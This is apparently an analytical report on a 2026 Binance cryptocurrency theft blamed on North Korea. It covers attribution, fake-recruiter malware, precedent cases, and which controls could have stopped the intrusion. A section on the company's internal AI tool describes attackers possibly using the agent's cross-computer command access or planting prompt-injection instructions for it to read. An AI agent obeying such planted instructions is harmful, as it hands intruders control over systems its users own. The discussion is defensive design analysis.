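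The money trail is fairly strong evidence of an experienced, well-organised group, and probably good evidence of North Korean involvement. The FBI's agreement with the two tracing companies adds less than it seems to, because they may all be relying on the same labels. Both companies also sell their services to government investigators.

### Malware and servers

Evidence from the hacked computers could be much stronger. Hackers often reuse their own programs and the servers that control them. If investigators found the same unpublished program in two break-ins, or two infected computers connecting to the same private server, coincidence would be unlikely. A careful attacker could plant another group's code to mislead investigators, but would first have to obtain it.

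None of this evidence appears to be public, and the FBI's list contains cryptocurrency addresses, not server addresses. Binance's co-chief executive Richard Teng said on 31 October that the attackers had used a "self-destruct mechanism" that destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Some evidence probably survived, because Binance later described what the malware on Engineer B's computer did. Investigators could compare the address of the server the malware contacted with those from earlier cases, and may already have done so.

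### How much does a fake interview prove?

Chainalysis, TRM Labs and the FBI had all named TraderTraitor, a group already known for using fake recruiters, before Binance told the public on 3 November that a fake recruiter had deceived Engineer B. The fake interview is more persuasive evidence of the group's involvement because the tracing companies had already accused it on other grounds. However, Binance's investigators also knew whom the FBI suspected and may have been looking for a fake recruiter.

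The closest precedent is the theft of $305 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024. CryptoSlate's *You’re Hired! North Korea’s new crypto scam starts with a job offer* summarises the FBI's account, in which a member of TraderTraitor posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and gave a malicious coding test to an engineer at Ginco, which supplied wallet software. *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to Binance executives, the hackers found Engineer B on LinkedIn too. In both cases the attackers used an engineer's job hunt to reach wallets that the engineer didn't own. The main difference is that Engineer B worked for the exchange itself rather than for a supplier.

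The Bybit theft resembles the later stage of the Binance theft. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for it as well, and *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* traces it to the compromise of a developer at Safe Wallet, whose software Bybit used. The attackers changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved a transaction that handed over control of a wallet. In both thefts, the attackers got valid signatures without stealing the keys, though at Binance the signing service approved their requests automatically. There is no public confirmation that a fake job interview started the Bybit theft, so the case is more useful for comparing the Binance theft with TraderTraitor's work than for comparing recruiting methods.

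Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, lost about $290 million earlier in 2026. Greig describes an operation that used fake companies and invented identities. Nisos, a security company, cites an industry group that called the theft a watershed and warned of attackers who build trust over months. The deception was similar to the one used on Engineer B, but the approach was longer than Engineer B's two interviews. The attribution is also less settled, as Greig writes of "alleged North Korean groups" and doesn't name TraderTraitor.

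Contagious Interview is a campaign that security researchers have followed since at least 2023. Insurance Journal's *‘It’s Scary’* (2025) describes one target, Humbert, whose supposed recruiter sent him a link for a "brief virtual interview" that would speed up his application. He became suspicious and ended the conversation. The security companies SentinelOne and Validin attributed the thefts in that article to the campaign.

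| Case | Date | Target | Method | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMM Bitcoin | 2024 | Japanese exchange, through an engineer at its wallet supplier | Fake LinkedIn recruiter and a malicious coding test | $305 million |
| Bybit | February 2025 | Exchange, through a developer at its wallet supplier | Compromised developer, then a disguised transaction | About $1.5 billion |
| Drift | 2026 | Trading platform | Fake companies and identities | About $290 million |
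| Contagious Interview | Since at least 2023 | Mostly individual job seekers and developers | Fake interviews that lead to malware | Many thefts, with no reliable total |

Contagious Interview also shows the limits of identifying hackers by their methods. Silent Push, a company that tracks hackers' servers, considers the group behind it separate from another North Korean group that targeted Bybit. Silent Push also found a file listing brands that the Contagious Interview hackers seemed to be impersonating, including Binance, Tether, Circle and Chainalysis. *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another suspected North Korean group, UNK_DeadDrop, that was using much the same methods by June 2026.

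A fake interview therefore strengthens the case against North Korea but does little to show which North Korean group was responsible. It also doesn't prove that North Korea was involved, because descriptions of the method have been public for years and other criminals can copy it.

### Did the attackers practise on smaller targets?

Chainalysis published an article on earlier fake interviews on the day of Binance's report. Basis Desk's *DPRK Fake Interview Scheme Behind Binance Hack* (2026), an AI-written summary, says that North Korean hackers made $14.3 million from dozens of these attacks over 18 months and perfected the method before using it on Binance.

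The Binance theft was worth more than 440 times as much as all of those attacks combined. Few job candidates can lead a thief to a large exchange's wallets. Chainalysis's total seems to leave out related schemes. Drift alone lost about 20 times that amount, apparently within the same 18 months, so Chainalysis evidently didn't count that theft as a fake interview. The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) reports that FaceStealer, a North Korea-linked operation that used fake video calls, stole even more.

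The idea that these dozens of attacks were practice for Binance is doubtful, because it assumes that the same people were behind all of them, or at least that the groups shared what they learned. If the FBI is right about DMM Bitcoin, TraderTraitor had already used a fake recruiter and a coding test to steal $305 million in 2024, before the 18 months began, so it didn't need another group's small thefts to learn that the method worked.

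There are far more victims than well-known thefts. StepSecurity cites a joint warning by the FBI, a US defence agency and authorities in Japan, Australia and Germany that North Korean fake-interview campaigns had infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries. The warning came out on 18 September 2026, the same month that Engineer B downloaded his assignment.

### AccuraSoftHire

In November the security company JFrog exposed AccuraSoftHire, the fake employer with the careers site and verified recruiters. AccuraSoftHire had also advertised jobs on Indeed and Glassdoor. Its coding test loaded malware, much as Engineer B's test did.

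According to StepSecurity, JFrog found no link to the Binance theft, and nothing published since connects the two beyond the similar method. The malware on Engineer B's computer replaced a tool for Python, while AccuraSoftHire's test used packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. This difference is only weak evidence of different attackers, because one group can easily prepare tests in two programming languages.

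StepSecurity found that two of the packages had been available for about five and seven months before npm replaced them on 12 and 13 November. The two had more than 4,000 downloads during the year, but many downloads come from automated systems that copy or scan npm packages, so the total isn't a count of victims.

The malware found its server by looking up an Ethereum wallet whose transactions contained the current address, so the attackers could move to a new server without changing the malware. Basis Desk says Chainalysis has seen a fivefold rise in attacks that hide instructions on blockchains in this way. The method helps attackers because nobody can delete the instructions, but investigators can read them too. StepSecurity decoded all 609 transactions that the wallet had sent since July and found eight server addresses, the last posted on 19 October.

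That was the day before the attackers at Binance moved from Engineer B's computer to two others. This is probably a coincidence, since the wallet was in use for months and StepSecurity doesn't claim a connection. But if Binance recorded which server Engineer B's computer contacted, it can check whether that server's address is one of the eight. A match would be much better evidence than another resemblance between fake companies, though not finding one would prove little, because one group can run many servers.

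### The 57 attempts that Binance stopped

Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026 before its report on 3 November, an average of one every five or six days. These attempts also involved compromised code packages, harmful browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing software.

Binance hasn't published a list of the attempts, so it isn't clear what it counts as one. An attempt could be a single message from a fake recruiter or a month of messages to ten engineers. Binance also hasn't said how it decided that the attempts were North Korean. If it relied mainly on their resemblance to known North Korean methods, ordinary criminals may have made some of them.

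The number sounds like a good record, and it may be one, but by definition it leaves out every attempt that Binance missed. Even a company that stops nearly all such attempts can expect to miss one eventually. Suppose that Binance has a 97% chance of stopping each attempt, and that the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of stopping all 57 is 0.97 multiplied by itself 57 times, or about 18%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

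1 − 0.97^57 ≈ 0.82, or about 82%.

If the chance of stopping each attempt rose to 99%, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 44%. The company would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to lower that to around 5%.

The 97% is an assumption for the example, and nobody outside Binance can calculate the real figure. Binance says it stopped all 57 of these attempts, so the calculation describes what a company should expect when it faces that many, not what happened in Binance's case.

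Real attempts aren't independent either. If attackers send the same malware to 57 engineers, the security software may well catch every copy or miss every copy. In the extreme case where all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is only 3%, but a success would infect all 57 computers. The odds also change as both sides learn. Binance can warn its staff after it catches a fake recruiter, and the attackers can find out what gave the recruiter away before they try the next engineer.

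## Which controls could have stopped the intrusion

In September 2024, two years before Engineer B's interviews, the FBI published advice for cryptocurrency companies, *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks*. The FBI told people not to take pre-employment tests on company computers. It recommended that companies holding a lot of cryptocurrency allow only approved programs to run on their devices and require approvals from several unconnected networks before moving money.

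A company that strictly followed all of this advice would have been very hard to rob the way Binance was, but it would also have slowed down nearly everyone who writes its software. Binance hasn't said how much of the advice it followed before the theft.

### Approved sources for software

Engineer A searched the internet for Homebrew, and the simplest way to prevent that is to give every engineer a Mac with the genuine program already installed. Workbrew recommends "organization sanctioned install paths", meaning that staff get software only through company-approved routes. Workbrew sells a product for this, but the advice is sound, and a company can follow much of it without buying anything.

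An approved route doesn't stop an engineer from pasting a command from a web page. To prevent that, the company has to block unapproved programs, as the FBI recommends. This works well for accountants, but programmers create a new program every time they build their code, so they need exceptions, which malware can also use. Blocking tools also tend to check programs rather than scripts, and a pasted command can run a script using software that Apple supplies with every Mac.

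Attackers can respond by tampering with the genuine packages, which Binance says they had already tried in 2026. Some companies wait a few days before accepting a new version of a package, hoping that someone else will find any malware first. That helps against attacks that researchers discover quickly, but two of the AccuraSoftHire packages had been public for months.

Better controls in June probably would not have prevented the theft. The attackers would have learned less about the wallet team, but they might still have found Engineer B.

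### Outside code and work computers

The FBI advises job candidates who must run code for a test to use a virtual machine on a computer with no connection to their current employer. If Engineer B had done this with the September download, the attackers would have had to find another way into Binance.

A company can't easily enforce this rule, because employees hide their job interviews. It could offer staff isolated machines for running unfamiliar code. Engineers would probably use them for a supplier's software, but few would run a rival's coding test on a machine whose records their manager might read. The company would have to make and keep a promise not to ask what the code was for.

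A more reliable control is to give engineers who can change the wallet systems a second computer that they use only for that work, with no web browsing, chat or personal downloads. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends such machines, which it calls privileged access workstations, for people who administer important systems. If Engineers A and C had kept their wallet credentials only on such computers, the attackers would have gained much less by taking over the engineers' everyday laptops.

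Giving 100 engineers a second laptop at $3,000 each would cost $300,000, less than 0.005% of what the attackers stole. The bigger problem is that working on two computers is inconvenient, which tempts people to copy files and passwords between them. Attackers could also hide a change in the wallet software and wait for an engineer to install it from the clean machine, but this would take longer and give colleagues who review the code a chance to notice.

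### What an internal AI tool should be able to do

Using two separate computers won't help much if an AI tool can run commands on both. Binance hasn't explained how the attackers used its AI tool on 20 October, so it is impossible to say which restriction would have stopped them, but some would have helped against more of the possible methods than others.

The most useful control is probably to give the tool only its user's permissions, and only on that user's own computer. If the attackers sent requests through Engineer B's account, this would have limited them to the access they already had. It would have done little against instructions planted for Engineer A's own agent to read.

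The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) argues that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. At an exchange, an agent that reads documents any employee can edit shouldn't also have access to wallet credentials. Shared add-ons for agents need the same review as other company code.

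Human approval is an effective safeguard only if the request goes to the owner of the computer that the agent would control, preferably on a separate device. If the tool had asked for approval on Engineer B's screen, the attackers could have clicked "yes" themselves.

Requests for human approval also have to be rare, because an engineer who approves 50 harmless agent actions a day will soon approve a harmful one. A company could require approval only when an agent wants to run commands on somebody else's computer or read stored credentials. This would slow some of the work Binance wanted agents for, such as responding to incidents at night. An emergency override would reduce the delay, but attackers would try to use it, so each use should alert the security team.

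### Would a shorter-lived token have helped?

Limiting deployment tokens to eight hours would probably have helped less than it seems. If the attackers copied the token on 20 October, that copy would have expired long before 29 October, but they apparently still controlled Engineer A's computer and could have copied a new one that day.

Tying the token to one device has a similar weakness. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, recommends binding access tokens to whoever received them, so that a stolen copy doesn't work elsewhere. It was written for OAuth, a widely used system for granting access to online services, but the principle also applies to deployment tokens. The attackers used Engineer A's token from Engineer C's computer. Binding would probably have prevented this, but they could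 then have tried again from Engineer A's computer.

Both measures are still worth having, because they force attackers to keep coming back and leave more traces. To shut out someone who controls the right laptop, the company also needs a step that malware can't perform, such as the engineer touching a physical security key before starting a container on the wallet servers. An attacker might still wait for a genuine deployment and substitute a malicious one just before the touch, so a second engineer should check what is about to run.

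The second check would have to be designed carefully, because the attackers controlled the computers of two people who worked on wallets. If approval had meant clicking a button on a laptop, they might have been able to approve their own request.

The *Application Container Security Guide* (2017), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also recommends that servers run only containers with a valid signature from an approved source. This would have stopped the attackers from running a container they had built themselves. If they instead ran their script inside one of Binance's own containers, Binance would also have had to prevent containers from running added scripts. Requiring signatures makes urgent repairs slower, because engineers must get a container signed before they can run it.

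### What the signing service should refuse

Limits on the signing service would have been the most valuable control, because they work no matter how attackers get in. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose and colleagues, 2020) advises companies not to trust a request merely because it comes from inside their network. Binance's signing service appears to have placed too much trust in the attackers' container because it was inside the network.

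One remedy is to have the withdrawal system sign each withdrawal it approves with its own key, and have the signing service reject any customer payment without that signature. Transfers of Binance's own money need a different rule, such as allowing them only to a list of company addresses that can't be changed without several people's approval and a day's wait. The attackers would then have had to break into the withdrawal system as well, or get their address onto the list without anyone noticing.

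The service should also refuse unusual kinds of message, such as EIP-7702 authorisations. An exchange's hot wallet has little need for these, so banning them would cause almost no disruption. But the attackers took nearly half the money with ordinary payments, so those need a separate limit.

Suppose the service will sign at most $50 million of outgoing payments in any ten minutes unless staff approve more. The theft lasted 231 minutes, which is at most 24 such periods, so the attackers could have taken no more than

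24 × $50 million = $1.2 billion.

That would still be one of the largest cryptocurrency thefts ever. But if staff had shut off the service after half an hour, the loss would have been about $150 million. A limit like this gives people time to react, which Binance's staff hardly had on 29 October.

A limit on withdrawals wouldn't necessarily bother many customers, though some large ones would sometimes have to wait. After Binance reopened withdrawals, it paid out $4.72 billion more than it took in over roughly two days, an average of about $16 million every ten minutes. Total withdrawals must have been higher than that net figure, and they come in bursts, so the limit might have to be well above $50 million per ten minutes.

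Where the limit is enforced matters as much as its size. If attackers can use a wallet engineer's token to replace the software that enforces the limit, they can remove it before stealing anything. In *Binance: no evidence of a key leak in a $6.3bn hack*, Heffernan (2026) recommends fixing what each key may authorise and checking it "away from the signer". This is good advice, but Heffernan also argues for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. That wouldn't have helped, because Binance's own system made the signatures and would have made post-quantum ones too.

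Separate checks need separate administrators, who then become targets. Human approval didn't prevent the Bybit theft because the attackers changed what the approvers saw. Approvers need to read the transaction on equipment that doesn't depend on the software used to request approval.

Binance could also keep less money in hot wallets. It said the $4.72 billion was about 3% of the assets on its platform, which implies a total of around $157 billion, of which the attackers stole about 4%. Halving the amount in hot wallets would roughly halve the most that a similar theft could take, and it wouldn't require sophisticated software. Staff would have to refill the wallets from cold storage more often, which is also risky. The Bybit theft happened during a routine transfer out of a cold wallet.

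### What Binance says it has changed

The measures in this table come from Binance's 3 November report and from Greig's account of it.

| Change | Link it addresses | What Binance hasn't described |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt or replaced systems and computers | The attackers' presence on the three engineers' computers, the AI tool and the servers | Whether the new systems have narrower permissions |
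| Retired credentials | The stolen deployment token | Whether new tokens expire sooner or work on only one device |
| Tighter device controls | The downloads in June and September | Whether engineers can still run unapproved code |
| Stronger risk controls for wallet services | The requests to the signing service | What the service now refuses, and who can change the rules |
| More AI-based anomaly detection | The weeks when nobody noticed the attackers | What it monitors, and whether it can block anything |
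| Faster emergency procedures | The delay in removing the attackers' authorisation | How long removal would take now |

Rebuilding systems and retiring credentials were necessary, but these steps mostly deal with attackers who have already got in. If Binance rebuilt the AI tool with the same permissions, the next person to take over an engineer's laptop could use the tool the same way.

Binance says it has "expanded" its AI-based detection of unusual behaviour, which implies that it had some before the theft. The earlier version either missed the attackers or raised alerts that nobody acted on in time. More detection will help only if staff can keep up with the false alarms. If a system monitors 5,000 computers and wrongly flags one in 100 each day, staff have to investigate 50 false alarms a day. At one in 1,000 there are five, which a security team can manage.

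Faster emergency procedures should reduce losses late in a theft, but on 29 October most of the money was gone before any procedure could have saved it.

Binance hasn't announced a rule about coding tests, a limit on how much it keeps in hot wallets, or new restrictions on what one employee's AI agent can do to another's computer. It may have introduced all of them. It has a good reason to keep exact limits secret, since a thief who knows that alarms start at $50 million could steal $49 million without triggering them. But it could say whether one engineer can still start a container that reaches the signing service, which would reassure customers without giving attackers much help.

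### The outside review

Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, the three firms Binance hired in November to review its security, don't appear to have published any findings. Basis Desk's *Binance Hires Mandiant and SlowMist for Security Audits* (2026), an AI-written summary of the announcement, reports that Binance gave no date for finishing the review or releasing the results. Jimmy Su, Binance's chief security officer, said the review would identify gaps in the architecture.

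According to Greig, a company will validate Binance's account of the theft and recommend further action. Binance hasn't said publicly whether that company is one of the three.

The most informative test would be for Binance to give the reviewers control of one ordinary engineer's laptop and two wallet engineers' laptops, then see whether they can get the signing service to sign a payment. The reviewers could publish the result without the method. If they succeeded, customers would learn more from that than from a list of new security products.

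### Better-trained staff or fewer routes to the wallets?

The events of September make a strong case for training. The fake interviews took place on a job platform and a chat app, where Binance's security software couldn't monitor them, so Engineer B was the only person at the company who could have noticed the deception. Following one piece of advice that the FBI had published two years earlier would have kept the malware off his work computer at almost no cost. Every technical control also depends on people to set it up properly and leave it switched on.

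Binance already knew about the danger, but nobody outside the company knows what training it gave Engineer B. He may never have heard the advice, or may have known it and run the test anyway.

Research on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or spread malware, gives some reason to doubt that training would work on every engineer, every time. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. The failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by less than two percentage points. This result may not fully apply here, because a fake job interview is a different kind of deception and a flat rule about company laptops is easier to remember than the signs of a suspicious email.

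*Phishing in Organizations* (2022), a 15-month study at a large company, found that training didn't make employees more resistant to phishing, but that those who reported suspicious emails did so quickly enough to help protect everyone else. For Binance, this suggests that making it safe to report a strange recruiter may help more than another course on recognising one. If the engineer could have told the security team about a job interview without his manager finding out, he might have asked about the coding test before running it, or at least admitted afterwards that he had run it.

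Training is even less useful against the later steps. As far as anyone has disclosed, Engineers A and C did nothing wrong on 20 October, and the attackers didn't need to deceive anyone to start the container or get the signatures. Awareness of hiring scams couldn't have helped there, and it wouldn't have helped much in June either, when the trap was a software download.

The opposing view is that someone will always be deceived, so no single engineer's computer should lead to the wallets. Thanh Nguyen, the chief executive of Verichains, similarly argues that companies should design systems in which automated break-ins fail, according to Basis Desk. Verichains earns money from testing such systems, but the Binance theft supports his argument, because the attackers reached the wallets through Engineer B's computer even though he apparently had no wallet access himself.

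However, a literal "no single computer" rule would have been too weak, because the attackers controlled three computers, including two that belonged to wallet engineers. A company that requires two approvals has to assume that the same intruder may control both approvers' laptops, which is why the FBI's advice about unconnected networks is useful. Limits on access can also weaken over time, because engineers ask for exceptions when a deadline is close, and a permission granted for one night may still be there a year later.

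The case for limits is still much stronger. Better training might have stopped this intrusion in September, but the attackers could have moved on to another engineer. A signing service that rejected payments without proof of approval would have obstructed them whichever engineer they deceived or bribed. Binance should do both, since a rule about coding tests takes little effort, but it should not spend a year teaching engineers to recognise fake recruiters while one stolen token can still start a container that gets payments signed.
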